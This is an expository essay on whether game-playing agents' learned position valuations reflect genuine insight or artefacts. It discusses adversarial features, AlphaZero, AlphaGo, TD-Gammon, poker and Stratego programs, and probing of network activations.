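A useful feature that fails the second condition is *non-robust*. To show that networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture so that a network mistook a dog for a cat, for example. They labelled that picture "cat" and trained a new network only on these altered pictures, all of which looked mislabelled to a person. When the wrong labels were chosen at random from ten categories, the new network still classified 63.3% of normal test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training, so it must have learned mainly from patterns that people cannot see.

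In a game, y can be the result, f a feature of the position, and the allowed changes those an opponent can make through legal moves. A feature that merely correlates with winning in self-play is non-robust if an opponent can produce it without the advantage that usually comes with it.

Later work questions how real these features are. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that the features were of little use to networks trained without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture, so they regard them as shortcuts specific to one way of training. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, add that some errors are specific to a single network. They altered pictures to fool one network but not others trained in the same way from different random starting points. Small random rotations,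 crops and similar changes to these pictures restored the right answer about 86% of the time, compared with under 5% for ordinary attack pictures.

Game researchers could train the same agent several times and compare the valuations it learns. A valuation that appears in only one run is probably an accident of that run, while one that appears in every run may reflect either the game or the training method that all the runs share.

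In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, Buckner (2020) argues that a pattern can be a real feature of the world, noise, or an artefact. Buckner defines an artefact as a systematic, reproducible pattern created by the interaction between an instrument and the world. The Doppler effect is an example. A passing train's horn seems to change pitch, and a naive listener might think the horn itself had changed. Someone who knows the cause can use the shift to work out the train's speed.

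Buckner's other main example comes from signal processing. When a sum of smooth waves approximates a signal that jumps suddenly, the sum overshoots beside the jump. The overshoot accurately shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height for the signal. In a heart recording, it could help separate the phases of a heartbeat, but it could also seriously mislead someone using the voltage to set a pacemaker.

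A value head's errors can be informative in the same way. If a network always exaggerates the danger to an exposed king, its evaluation is wrong but can still draw a player's attention to the king. An artefact can therefore be useful, provided people know where it comes from. Buckner suggests finding out by applying many different methods to the same data, since a pattern that they all find independently is less likely to be an artefact. But it is hard to know what to vary. Five convolutional networks trained by self-play might agree because of the game, the convolutions or the self-play.

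### Insight in animals and in AlphaGo

Halina uses "insight" to mean a way of solving problems. Psychologists who study it in animals look for the ability to try out actions mentally before performing them and to reason from properties that carry over to new situations. Clever behaviour can easily mislead observers. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to fetch food, apparently because she understood how hooks work. Researchers later learned that her species makes hooked tools in the wild, so an inherited routine might also explain what she did.

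Halina thinks AlphaGo has the first capacity, because its search tries out moves in simulated games before it plays one, but lacks the second. A human Go player can adapt to Tibetan Go, which awards extra points for occupying all four corners of the board, but AlphaGo cannot. Halina still credits AlphaGo with a form of creativity, because it transformed how people think about Go.

New rules change the optimal values, so AlphaGo can fail at Tibetan Go even if its valuations of ordinary Go are right. The failure does show that a learned value lacks the reasons a player would need to adapt it. A player who knows why a corner point matters can work out what the bonus adds. Requiring a valuation to hold under new rules would still be too strict. A fairer requirement is that it hold in unfamiliar positions under the same rules.

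### Five tests on a rook pawn

Suppose a chess agent raises its estimate of a position's value by 0.15 whenever one of its pawns on the edge of the board has advanced far into enemy territory. In 80% of the self-play positions with such a pawn, the enemy king has castled nearby, and the advance raises the average result between strong players by 0.20. In the other 20%, the king is elsewhere, and the advance lowers the average result by 0.05 because the pawn is hard to defend. The average effect is 0.8 × 0.20 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.15. The agent's bonus is therefore right on average, but 0.05 too low when the king is near and 0.20 too high when it is not.

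The most direct test is agreement with optimal value. Computers have solved chess endings with few pieces, so researchers can check whether the advance keeps the best possible result. Suppose it does so in 340 of the 400 solved endings where the agent prefers it, or 85%. If a random legal move would have kept the result in 80%, the advance does only five percentage points better than chance. Researchers can also learn little from these endings about the middle of the game, where attacks on the king usually happen. Optimal values are only wins, draws and losses, so they cannot be used to confirm a bonus of 0.15 in a drawn position, even though the bonus may be an accurate forecast of which side will make a mistake.

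Researchers can also test whether a valuation is stable by trying the agent against unfamiliar opponents and in unfamiliar positions. They might start 400 games from otherwise level positions in which the rook pawn has advanced and the enemy king is far away. Suppose the agent predicts an average result of 0.15, but the games average −0.05. If 64% of them are draws, the standard error is about 0.03, so the gap is much too large to be chance and the valuation fails the test. Passing would have shown only that these opponents and positions did not expose a flaw. Geirhos and colleagues add that a good test needs a well-defined right answer. A strange value for an unfamiliar position, such as a random scatter of pieces, proves nothing until someone establishes the true value.

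Another test is whether the valuation influences the agent's choice of moves, as the argument from winning assumes. Researchers can suppress the bonus inside the network and let the agent choose again. Suppose the agent advanced the pawn in 30% of suitable positions before the change. If it still does so in 29%, the policy head is mostly responsible, and the results of advancing the pawn should not be attributed to the bonus. If the figure falls to 12%, the bonus clearly affects the choice. But the same drop could occur if the bonus were a harmful shortcut that the agent relied on, so it would not show that the bonus reflects insight.

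One test of insight is whether the agent has compressed many cases into a simple general rule. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, compare two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of observations and is right 83% of the time. The other calculates it from Newton's laws and is right only 76% of the time, because it ignores air resistance. Someone who judges by results will say that the table understands falling objects better, but someone who judges by internal structure will choose the formula, because it captures how distance depends on time. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise says that a language model reaches principled understanding when it stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact mechanism that connects them.

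For the rook pawn, a good general rule is "worth 0.20 if the enemy king has castled on that side, and −0.05 otherwise". The agent's rule, "worth 0.15", is shorter, but its mean squared error is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.20² = 0.01, while the longer rule has none. Brevity alone would favour the shortcut, so a rule also has to predict new cases accurately. Judging rules by brevity can also be unfair, because some knowledge may have no short statement. Shevchenko (2025), in *Tacit Knowledge*, describes the move from Deep Blue to AlphaZero as a shift from explicit knowledge to opaque, tacit knowledge. Buckner makes a related point about birds with four types of colour receptor, which can see contrasts in plumage that are real but invisible to most people.

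The last test is whether the agent's valuation helps other players, which researchers have tried with grandmasters. Suppose a coach teaches club players the agent's rule of pushing the rook pawn, and their average score rises from 50% to 53%. The rule is wrong, but it works because most of their opponents castle on that side and defend poorly. A correct valuation can fail this test if it depends on follow-up moves that the players cannot find.

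After all five tests, the best verdict is that the valuation contains an insight about castled kings, but applying that insight to every other position is an artefact. Buckner discusses such mixtures of a useful, robust feature and a useless one, and suggests treating them as unwanted artefacts because a better feature could always replace them.

This artefact may not be exploitable. The agent's estimate is 0.20 too high when the king is far away, but advancing the pawn makes its position only 0.05 worse than leaving the pawn at home would. An opponent who worsened their own position by 0.10 to provoke the advance would lose more than they gained. The danger of an error depends on how much the resulting moves worsen the agent's position, which can be much less or much more than the error itself.

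### Right for one opponent, or by the wrong rule

Some valuations are correct only against opponents who play like the agent. Suppose an agent has never learned to block the rook pawn. It might value the advance at 0.30, which is the correct average for games against itself, although the advance is worth nothing against a player who knows how to block it. The 0.30 is an artefact as a claim about chess, but anyone who knows its source can use it to judge how badly the agent defends against this attack.

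A value can also be correct even when the rule behind it is wrong. David Wu, KataGo's author, suggested in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that KataGo counts liberties by a method that fails when a group forms a large ring. Wu estimated that rings that matter arise naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000, so the method would nearly always give the right count.

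Such a rule may give perfectly good values in ordinary positions, but it is not an insight, even if one could defend it as a simplification. Chen and colleagues report that philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires accurate representations, given how much science relies on idealisations such as frictionless planes. Newton's formula also fails when air resistance matters, but a physicist knows what the formula leaves out and can tell when that matters. A value head can give a ring just as confident a value as any other group, so players can rely on the rule safely only once someone has found where it breaks down.

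### Human blind spots

Human experts would fail some of these tests too. Halina compares Go proverbs to *functional fixedness*, the tendency to see an object only in its usual role. In a classic experiment, people receive a candle, matches and a box of tacks, and have to attach the lit candle to a wall. Few think of tacking the box to the wall as a shelf, because they see it as a container. Similarly, a player who has relied on a proverb successfully for years may find it hard to see the merits of a second-line move. Buckner also cites an experiment in which altered pictures fooled people who had limited time to look at them.

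A single blind spot doesn't prove a lack of understanding, because if it did, nobody would understand chess or Go. Kahn's argument comes close to assuming that it does. Losing to an engine shows that an expert is weaker, but understanding comes in degrees, and a weaker player can still understand a great deal. Kahn concedes that the argument doesn't work for Go, because people beat top programs in 2023. If losing showed a lack of understanding, those defeats would count against the programs too. Kahn also observes that AlphaZero might have scored positions differently after a different number of training games. That is a reason for caution about its scores, since optimal values don't depend on the amount of training.

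People make mistakes too, so the test for insight cannot be a standard that no player could meet, though this does not make an agent's valuations any more reliable. Blind spots are more serious in an agent than in a person. A human expert who falls for a trick can work out what happened and avoid it in the next game, but a network that has finished training will keep making the same mistake, and so will every copy of it.

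### One agent, many valuations

Training reduces a network's average error but doesn't require it to evaluate every kind of position in the same way. The network can learn a sound rule for one kind and a convenient correlation for another. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes a similar mixture in language models, which use different kinds of mechanism in parallel. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same optimisation process produces both breakthroughs and exploits. An agent's winning record is therefore a good reason to trust its valuations in general, though any particular one is still worth checking because the record leaves some positions untested.

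Chen and colleagues recommend asking whether a specific system understands a specific target. For a chess agent, the system could be the value head alone or the whole engine with 800 simulations per move, and the target could be one type of position. Researchers can test whether AlphaZero's value head, without search, correctly judges a rook pawn's advance against a castled king, but the claim that "AlphaZero understands chess" is too vague to test. If the advance proved worthless against a king in the centre, that would refute a general claim about rook pawns but not the claim about castled kings.

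## Comparing the agents' valuations with expert opinion

The valuations of game-playing agents have publicly conflicted with expert opinion since the early 1990s. Researchers read some of these valuations directly from the agent's network and inferred others from its moves. Longer play or deeper analysis has since settled several of these disagreements, usually but not always in the agent's favour.

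### TD-Gammon's opening move

In backgammon, each player moves fifteen checkers around a board of 24 points according to the dice. If a checker is alone on a point, the opponent can hit it by landing there, which sends it back to the start. Two checkers on the same point are safe and block the opponent. Experts used to play an opening roll of 4-1 by moving one checker from their 13-point to their 9-point and *slotting* another, which meant moving it from the 6-point to the 5-point, where it stood alone. If it wasn't hit, they could cover it with a second checker next turn and hold one of the best points on the board. But 15 of the opponent's 36 possible rolls hit it, setting the player back 20 steps in the race.

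TD-Gammon preferred to *split*, using the 1 to separate the two checkers furthest from home. Its network estimated the probability of each kind of result, and the program combined these into an *equity*, the average number of points won per game. A gammon, in which the loser has not yet taken any checkers off the board, counts double, so

$$E = P(\text{win}) - P(\text{loss}) + P(\text{gammon won}) - P(\text{gammon lost})$$

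where wins and losses include gammons. Tesauro, in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995), gave equities of +0.005 for splitting and −0.014 for slotting. Tesauro also ran rollouts, in which the program plays a position to the end many times with different dice and averages the results. They left splitting at +0.005 and lowered slotting to −0.040.

Nobody could notice a difference of 0.045 points per game just by playing. If the standard deviation of a single game's result is about 1.25 points, a player would need more than 6,000 games with each move before the gap reached two standard errors. Experts had therefore chosen between the moves by argument and habit, and the agent had far more data.

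A rollout is better evidence than the network's first estimate because it uses game results. But TD-Gammon played both sides, so if it handled slotted positions badly, the rollout would have undervalued slotting too. Tournament players nevertheless tried splitting, did well with it, and within a few years had almost stopped slotting. This was a slight overcorrection, because later programs also favoured splitting with 4-1 and 5-1 but found the two moves nearly equal with 2-1. Slotting with that roll returned to tournaments around 2006.

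The strong backgammon player Kit Woolsey thought TD-Gammon weighed risk against safety better than any human, but the program sometimes played badly in endings that required exact calculation. Backgammon suits a learned value function unusually well. The dice lead self-play into a wide variety of positions, and they also mean that a small change, such as one misplaced checker, usually shifts the winning chances slightly instead of reversing the result. TD-Gammon's success at judging positions that don't require exact calculation is therefore only modest evidence about learned value functions in chess or Go.

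### What a knight is worth

Chess players learn to count a knight or a bishop as three pawns, a rook as five and a queen as nine. AlphaZero's network stores no such numbers, but piece values can be estimated from its games. For *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Nenad Tomašev, other DeepMind researchers and the former world champion Kramnik trained AlphaZero from scratch on each of nine altered versions of chess. They then looked for the piece values that best predicted the results of its self-play games.

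For each position, let d_i be the number of White's pieces of type i minus the number of Black's. The model predicts the result as

$$\hat{z} = \tanh\Big(\sum_i w_i d_i\Big)$$

where tanh squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1. The researchers chose the weights w_i that minimised the squared difference between the prediction and the actual result, and divided them all by the pawn's weight. If a pawn's weight were 0.2, for example, an extra pawn would predict an average result of 0.20, and an extra rook, at 5.63 pawns, would predict 0.81.

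| Rules | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional count | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| AlphaZero, ordinary chess | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| AlphaZero, pawns may always advance two squares | 1 | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| AlphaZero, pawns may also step sideways | 1 | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The values for ordinary chess are close to the traditional ones, although AlphaZero never saw a human game. They also change sensibly when the rules do. Since the pawn is the unit, a stronger pawn makes every other piece appear less valuable. But rooks also lose value relative to knights: a rook is worth 1.85 knights in ordinary chess and only 1.66 when pawns can step sideways. No human tradition existed for these rules, so the values must come from AlphaZero's games.

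In one apparent disagreement with experts, the fitted values make a rook and a pawn (6.63) worth more than a bishop and a knight (6.38), while strong players usually prefer the bishop and knight in the middle of the game. This probably doesn't mean the experts are wrong, because the model gives each piece a single value for the whole game. Rooks tend to gain strength as the board empties, so endings may have raised the rook's average.

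The regression also takes less into account than the value head. AlphaZero rarely gives up a knight without getting something in return. Suppose a side averages −0.8 after simply losing a knight and 0 after sacrificing one soundly. If a quarter of the positions with a missing knight come from such sacrifices, the average across all of them is −0.6, and the regression undervalues the knight. The value head receives the whole board, so it can rate the two kinds of position differently.

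The piece values in the table summarise AlphaZero's games, and AlphaZero never uses them to choose a move. A more direct way to measure how it values a knight would be to remove one from a position and compare the value head's outputs before and after, though the altered position might be unlike anything in training. Researchers have also fitted piece values to the value head's output at successive stages of training.

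### AlphaZero's rook pawns and sacrifices

AlphaZero often advances its rook pawns. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan describe in *Game Changer* (2019) how it pushes the pawn up to the enemy king's castled position and often leaves it there for a long time. The pawn takes squares away from the king, and the threat of checkmate on a square next to the pawn ties down the defending pieces. Players were traditionally taught that such an advance neglects the centre and can leave a weak pawn behind. The Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen was known for the idea decades before AlphaZero, but the program used it more often than experts thought justified.

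Sadler and Regan also describe sacrifices of a pawn or more for active pieces, with no forced way to win the material back. A hand-written evaluation subtracts a fixed amount for the missing pawn, and its bonuses for active pieces may not make up for that. AlphaZero's value head can rate the position highly if similar positions led to wins in self-play.

In a longer match against Stockfish, whose results DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. That result makes it hard to dismiss the style as unsound, but the score of about 57% reflects all of AlphaZero's play and doesn't show how much advancing the rook pawns contributed. Stockfish's formula at the time may also have underrated the danger from an advanced rook pawn, in which case the habit would have worked better against Stockfish than against an opponent that recognised the danger.

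Sadler and Regan inferred the style mostly from moves, which reflect the policy head and the search as well as the value head. They also chose games that would teach readers something, so their book is a good guide to how the attacks work but not to how often they succeed. Measuring that would require starting many games from the same positions, with and without the pawn's advance.

### Move 37 and Move 78

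Move 37 is the best-known disagreement between an agent and human experts, and people often cite the figure of one in 10,000 for it. This was AlphaGo's estimate of the probability that a human would play the move, and it came from a policy network first trained on human games. It measures how unconventional the move was, not how good it was.

AlphaGo chose the move because its search found good results in the positions that followed. A large search can choose a move even when the policy head gives it almost no probability. With AlphaZero's formula, a weight of c = 2 and a million visits to the other moves, a move with probability 0.0001 gets an exploration bonus of 2 × 0.0001 × √1,000,000 = 0.2, which may be enough for the search to try it. If the value estimates are then high, the search visits the move more often.

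Dharna and colleagues collected an account from Marc Lanctot, who watched the game in DeepMind's London office. His colleague Lucas Baker was explaining the moves to the room, but stopped at this one to try to work out the reason for it. For the next hour or two, the staff were unsure how the game would go, so even people who had worked on AlphaGo could not tell whether the move was brilliant or a malfunction. AlphaGo won, and David Silver later said that the stone had helped form the pattern in the centre that decided the game.

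AlphaGo's win in this game is weak evidence that the move was good, since the program won four of the five games in the match and might have won this one with a conventional move too. The evidence for fifth-line shoulder hits in general is stronger. According to Silver, Go players now consider them reasonable, which means that players with good reason to look for a refutation have used the move without finding one.

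Two games later, Lee Sedol played Move 78, a wedge between AlphaGo's stones in the centre, and went on to win. AlphaGo had given this move a probability of about one in 10,000 as well. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, reported during the game that AlphaGo's mistake was its reply at Move 79. The value network still gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at that point, and its estimate fell sharply only around Move 87.

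Within a week, the same agent therefore judged one very unlikely move correctly, against expert opinion, and misjudged another. The second case is better evidence about the value function because DeepMind reported the network's output and the error became clear within a few moves.

### Corner patterns in Go

The disagreement about the 3-3 point, which is on the third line from both edges of a corner, involves many games. When an opponent has a stone on the neighbouring 4-4 point, a player can invade at 3-3 and take the corner, but the opponent gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board. Teachers used to say that an early invasion gives away too much influence for a small territory.

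An improved version of AlphaGo won all 60 of its online games against top professionals around the new year of 2017. It often invaded early and usually left out the second-line exchange that had traditionally finished the sequence. That exchange secures the corner but also removes weaknesses from the opponent's wall. Without it, the wall is worth less, so the old objection to invading early is much weaker.

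DeepMind later published AlphaGo's winning percentages for thousands of opening positions. These percentages were calculated using search, and they let players compare an invasion with its alternatives instead of guessing its value from AlphaGo's choice. Leela Zero and KataGo, which learned from their own games, also came to invade early. Their agreement is only partly independent evidence, since they share much of AlphaGo's method. Professionals tested the invasion in a different way, by adopting it and playing it against each other.

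AlphaGo Zero shows how such preferences develop. It rediscovered the human corner sequences and then replaced some of them. Silver mentions a replaced sequence with a knight's-move pincer, an attack on a stone from the side. The program also learned in a different order from human students. It came to handle ladders, which beginners meet in their first lessons, only quite late in its 40 days of training.

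The program dropped some human sequences, but this is only weak evidence against them, because a small preference can grow as the search and the policy head reinforce each other during training. If one sequence gives a winning chance of 50.2% and another 50.0%, the agent may almost never play the second, even though no human could exploit the difference. We can tell whether a dropped sequence is a mistake or a near-equal alternative only by comparing the agent's values for the two sequences.

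### Poker bets that experts avoided

Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em in January 2017. It won 14.7 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands over 120,000 hands. Dharna and colleagues call it neural-network-based, but Libratus used no neural network. It stored its strategy in tables and improved it by *counterfactual regret minimisation*, a form of self-play that keeps a running total for every action in every situation:

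$$R_T(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\,[\,q_t(a) - v_t\,]$$

Here q_t(a) is the value of always choosing action a in that situation in round t, and v_t is the value of the mixture the program used. The full method also weights each round by how likely the cards and the opponent's choices were to lead to that situation. In the next round, the program plays each action in proportion to its total, ignoring negative totals. If the totals are −20 for folding, 30 for calling and 10 for going all-in, it calls 75% of the time and goes all-in 25%. In a two-player game, the average strategy over all rounds approaches an equilibrium.

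Libratus's most striking tactic was the *overbet*, a bet larger than the pot. Brown recalls that people usually bet between 25 and 100 into a pot of 100, or 150 if they felt adventurous, while Libratus sometimes bet about 10,000. Professionals holding the second-best possible hand could spend five minutes deciding whether to call. They lost even though they received a log each evening of every hand the program had held, including those it had not shown.

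A simplified hand explains why overbets can be correct. Suppose the pot is P and only one player can bet. This player holds an unbeatable hand 40% of the time and a worthless one otherwise, and the opponent always holds something in between. The player bets every unbeatable hand and adds enough bluffs that the opponent gains nothing by calling. For a bet of B, that means B/(P + B) bluffs for each unbeatable hand. Each bet then wins the pot on average, so the player's expected winnings are

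$$0.4\,P\left(1 + \frac{B}{P+B}\right)$$

With 100 in the pot, a bet of 100 is worth 60 and a bet of 1,000 is worth about 76, because the larger bet allows more bluffs. A huge bet can lose a great deal, however, if the opponent sometimes holds the best hand or if the bettor bluffs too often or too rarely. The professionals were wrong to reject overbetting itself, but they had been right about most of the overbets they had seen, which came from weak players who made these mistakes.

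This is the clearest case of strategic insight among the disagreements here, because people can work out the reason for the bet without the program. Brown took the opponents' struggle to decide as a sign of good play, but that is weaker evidence. A balanced bet makes a middling hand hard to play because calling and folding are worth the same, although people also hesitate over bets that are merely unfamiliar.

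Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's six-player poker program, agreed with professionals about *limping* but not about *donk bets*. Limping means entering the hand by just matching the big blind, and experts advise against it from every seat except the small blind. Pluribus tried limping during self-play and then largely dropped it. But it made many more donk bets than professionals do. A donk bet opens a new round of betting after the player ended the previous round by calling, and players generally considered it a beginner's mistake.

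The match evidence for Pluribus is weaker. Playing against five professionals at a time for 10,000 hands, it won an estimated 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. This supports the claim that it was stronger than its opponents, but doesn't show how much of the margin, if any, came from its donk bets. Equilibrium strategies also lack their usual guarantee with more than two players, so self-play gives less assurance that a habit would work against other opponents.

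### Ataraxos and the habits of a Stratego player

In Stratego, each player first arranges 40 hidden pieces and then tries to capture the enemy Flag. Sokota and colleagues report how top players described Ataraxos's style. It placed valuable pieces near the front more often than people do, and put Bombs, which cannot move, in the third and fourth rows. It also hid the Flag in a back corner more often, although people consider that position hard to defend. It kept its Scouts, weak pieces that can cross the board in one move, until late in the game. It made some bluffs that humans consider far too risky, but used others sparingly.

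Ataraxos also differed from people in ways that did not involve taking more risk. It was more willing to accept a draw in the opening when continuing would have lost on average, as it did in one game against Pim Niemeijer. When behind, it stalled and harassed its opponents. Some players consider this rude, but manners are not part of what the value function estimates.

These descriptions are impressions, and the players did not count how often each habit occurred or test the habits separately. But the match was a demanding test of the style as a whole. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt, had three weeks to find a weakness and received a bonus for each win, but won only 1 of 20 games. Visitors to the 2025 world championship then won 2 of 40. The program could still have an unsound habit that can be exploited only by a plan none of these people found.

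An experiment with search shows that the same agent's valuations can also mislead. Ataraxos plays out its options with its own network, and a penalty keeps the resulting move probabilities close to the network's original ones. The agent was rated 2095 without search and 2218 with it, but when Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty, the rating fell to 1733. They explain that the search had exploited quirks of its own network that other opponents didn't share. The estimated values were good predictions for games against that network, but relying on them without the penalty led to much worse play against other opponents.

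DeepNash, an earlier agent from DeepMind, won 42 of 50 counted games on a Stratego website in 2022. According to Sokota and colleagues, most strong players had left the site by then, and those who remained did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it met. The 2022 result alone was therefore too little evidence to treat its unusual habits as lessons in strategy.

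### A superhuman agent with no famous moves

Superhuman agents don't always yield surprising ideas. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for an online war game in which players expand across a partly hidden map and try to capture the enemy's base, called the general. The agent won 199 of 269 games against the two top-ranked humans. The paper describes no valuation or habit that contradicted expert practice.

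Straka and colleagues found an attention head, a component that selects which parts of the board the network uses, that seemed to track where the enemy general might be. In one game, after no attack had come, it settled on the furthest of three candidate locations. They read this as an inference that a closer enemy would already have attacked, which is how an experienced player might reason.

The agent also provides a test of the familiar human view that more land and a larger army are good. Straka and colleagues compared agents rewarded only for winning with agents also rewarded for gains in land and army. From an early comparison, they concluded that the extra reward eventually hurt performance because it drew training towards positions that were rich in material but not necessarily winning. In a later comparison of four pairs of runs, the agents with the extra reward finished 93 rating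 points ahead on average, although two of the pairs were level. Since more data overturned a plausible explanation here, explanations of why an agent's valuation is better than a human's also deserve caution.

### Which disagreements people retell

Settling a disagreement shows who was right, but usually not why. TD-Gammon's equities favour splitting by 0.045 points in the rollouts, and they would be the same whether the network had learned something about flexibility or only about the danger of being hit. Players explained the move afterwards, but a good player can explain almost any strong move in hindsight, and could probably have explained the opposite move if the rollout had favoured it. The overbet is different because the arithmetic predicts both when it should work and when it should fail.

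The larger difficulty is that the famous cases are not a fair sample. Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 anecdotes because the results were surprising. In one, the expert Markus Zijlstra describes a game of Diplomacy in which Diplodocus, playing England, abandoned its entire homeland and with it the ability to build new units. It later fought its way back and finished in an extremely strong position. The game shows that such a retreat can work, but we would need the results of many similar retreats to know whether it usually does.

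Suppose an agent makes 100 moves that experts consider odd and that matter to the result, and half of them are mistakes. If commentators discuss 20 of the 50 good moves and only 2 of the 50 mistakes, 91% of the odd moves that people hear about will be good, compared with 50% of all the odd moves. A brilliant move wins a game and is given a name, while a superhuman agent's mistake often goes unpunished because the agent wins anyway. Many mistakes never look like disagreements, because people who trust the agent assume that they have failed to understand the move.

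Move 78 escaped this filter because it made AlphaGo lose a game in front of a huge audience. Such defeats are rare in ordinary play, so the known errors are a poor guide to the number of hidden ones. The celebrated moves prove that agents have corrected expert opinion on particular points, but they cannot show what share of surprising valuations are correct. A player needs to know that share before trusting the next one.

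Researchers could estimate that share by fixing the sample before looking at the results. They might take every position in a set of games where the agent's choice differs from a professional panel's, and have an independently designed engine analyse both moves in depth. If the agent's move were worse in 30 of 200 such positions, the error rate would be 15%, with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. The blind review of games by SAI and Leela Zero came close to this design, but its reviewers were amateurs and looked only at games the agents had won.

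## Decoding concepts and input dependence from the network

Researchers use two main methods to find out why an agent's network values a position as it does. One is to train a small model, called a *probe*, to predict a human concept such as king safety from the numbers inside the network. The other is *attribution*, which traces an output back to parts of the input, for example by removing each piece in turn and measuring how the value changes. The best-known studies using either method date from 2019 to 2023. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 extended both methods to newer networks, including language models, and found more of the methods' limits.

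### How a probe works

AlphaZero's chess network processes a position in 20 layers before the policy head and value head produce their outputs. Each layer computes 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 *activations* in all. A concept, for this purpose, is anything that a program can calculate from the position, such as "1 if the side to move has both bishops, otherwise 0". The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to predict the concept. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, chose the weights **w** and a constant b that minimise

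$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_n + b - c_n\big)^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1 + \lambda|b|$$

Here **z**_n is one layer's activations for position n, and c_n is the concept's true value. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe first converts its total into a probability.

The term ‖**w**‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. With λ = 0.01, a weight of 0.5 adds 0.005 to the total, so it lowers the total only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.005. This *sparsity penalty* sets most weights to zero, so the probe relies on a few activations. Without it, a probe with 16,384 weights could fit many accidental patterns in its training positions. The penalty can also hide real information. If a network marks a threatened queen on the square it occupies, a sparse probe may keep only the weights for the squares where queens are most often attacked and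 miss threats on other squares.

The usual score for a probe is r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. An r² of 0.75 means the probe's squared error is a quarter of what guessing the average would produce.

### Controls for probes

Testing a probe on positions it never saw in training shows whether it has merely memorised examples. McGrath and colleagues held back 30,000 positions for this. They also trained probes to predict random numbers, which should be impossible. Other probes used the network's input instead of a layer. If these are just as accurate, the network's calculations have not made the concept easier to read.

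It is also useful to compare the trained network with an untrained one, which turns AlphaZero's 7,616 input numbers into 16,384 activations. Some of these random combinations will make a concept easier to read by luck. Suppose a probe detects forks with 85% accuracy from a trained network, 78% from an untrained one and 70% from the input. Training then accounts for only seven of the 15 percentage points gained over the input. McGrath and colleagues could make this comparison because they probed saved versions of the network from its random start to the millionth training step.

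A network cannot add information that the position lacks, but it can make the existing information easier to use. Researchers therefore keep probes simple, since a powerful probe could compute the concept on its own. Whether a simple probe finds a concept can depend on how researchers define it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes an example from the board game Othello, where researchers trained a language model on lists of moves and tried to read the board from its activations. Linear probes made many errors, but small neural networks used as probes were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. Linear probes succeeded later, when other researchers used them to predict whether each disc belonged to the side to move instead of whether it was black or white.

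Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present in the network, not that the network uses it. A probe could detect an advanced rook pawn perfectly even if the network's value head does not use that information. It could also be detecting something that is correlated with the concept rather than the concept itself.

### What the probes found in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues took their chess positions from about 100,000 human games. They drew concepts from the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 8, the program AlphaZero had beaten, and added 116 of their own, such as forks, pins and contested files. Since the positions stayed the same throughout, any change in a probe's accuracy had to come from the network.

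The probe for Stockfish's total score did badly during the first 16,000 training steps, then improved quickly and levelled off at about 128,000 steps. From 64,000 steps onwards, its r² was above 0.75 after the tenth layer. Many other concepts started becoming readable at around 32,000 steps. A second training run developed in much the same way. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so it did not copy these concepts from people.

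Accuracy also varied with depth. Checks and possible captures of the queen became decodable over the first few layers, as expected if each layer passes information only to neighbouring squares. The probe for whether the opponent threatens mate in one kept improving throughout the network. AlphaZero's network therefore seems to calculate at least one move ahead without any search.

Threats and the difference in piece counts were easiest to read in early layers and much harder in later ones. The later layers may have used this information and then discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Some concepts, many of them about pawns, could not be read in any layer. The sparsity penalty may be part of the reason, because pawns are numerous and information about them may be spread over many activations.

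McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore that a queen is about to be captured, because Stockfish's search plays out captures before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account. These errors therefore reflect how the two programs divide the work between evaluation and search, rather than a disagreement about chess.

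### Predicting the value head from human concepts

To connect the concepts with AlphaZero's valuations, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the value head's output directly from them:

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{c} + b)$$

where **c** lists the values of the concepts. This resembles the earlier regression that estimated piece values from AlphaZero's game results, but now the target is the value head's own output. They fitted the weights separately for each saved version of the network. With piece counts as the only concepts, the weights settled close to the traditional piece values after about 128,000 steps.

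They then predicted the value head's output from six broader Stockfish concepts, scaled so that their weights were comparable. Material became predictive at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. Space, which measures safe territory behind a player's pawns, contributed less and became predictive later. Imbalance, which covers particular combinations of pieces, had a small negative weight and contributed almost nothing.

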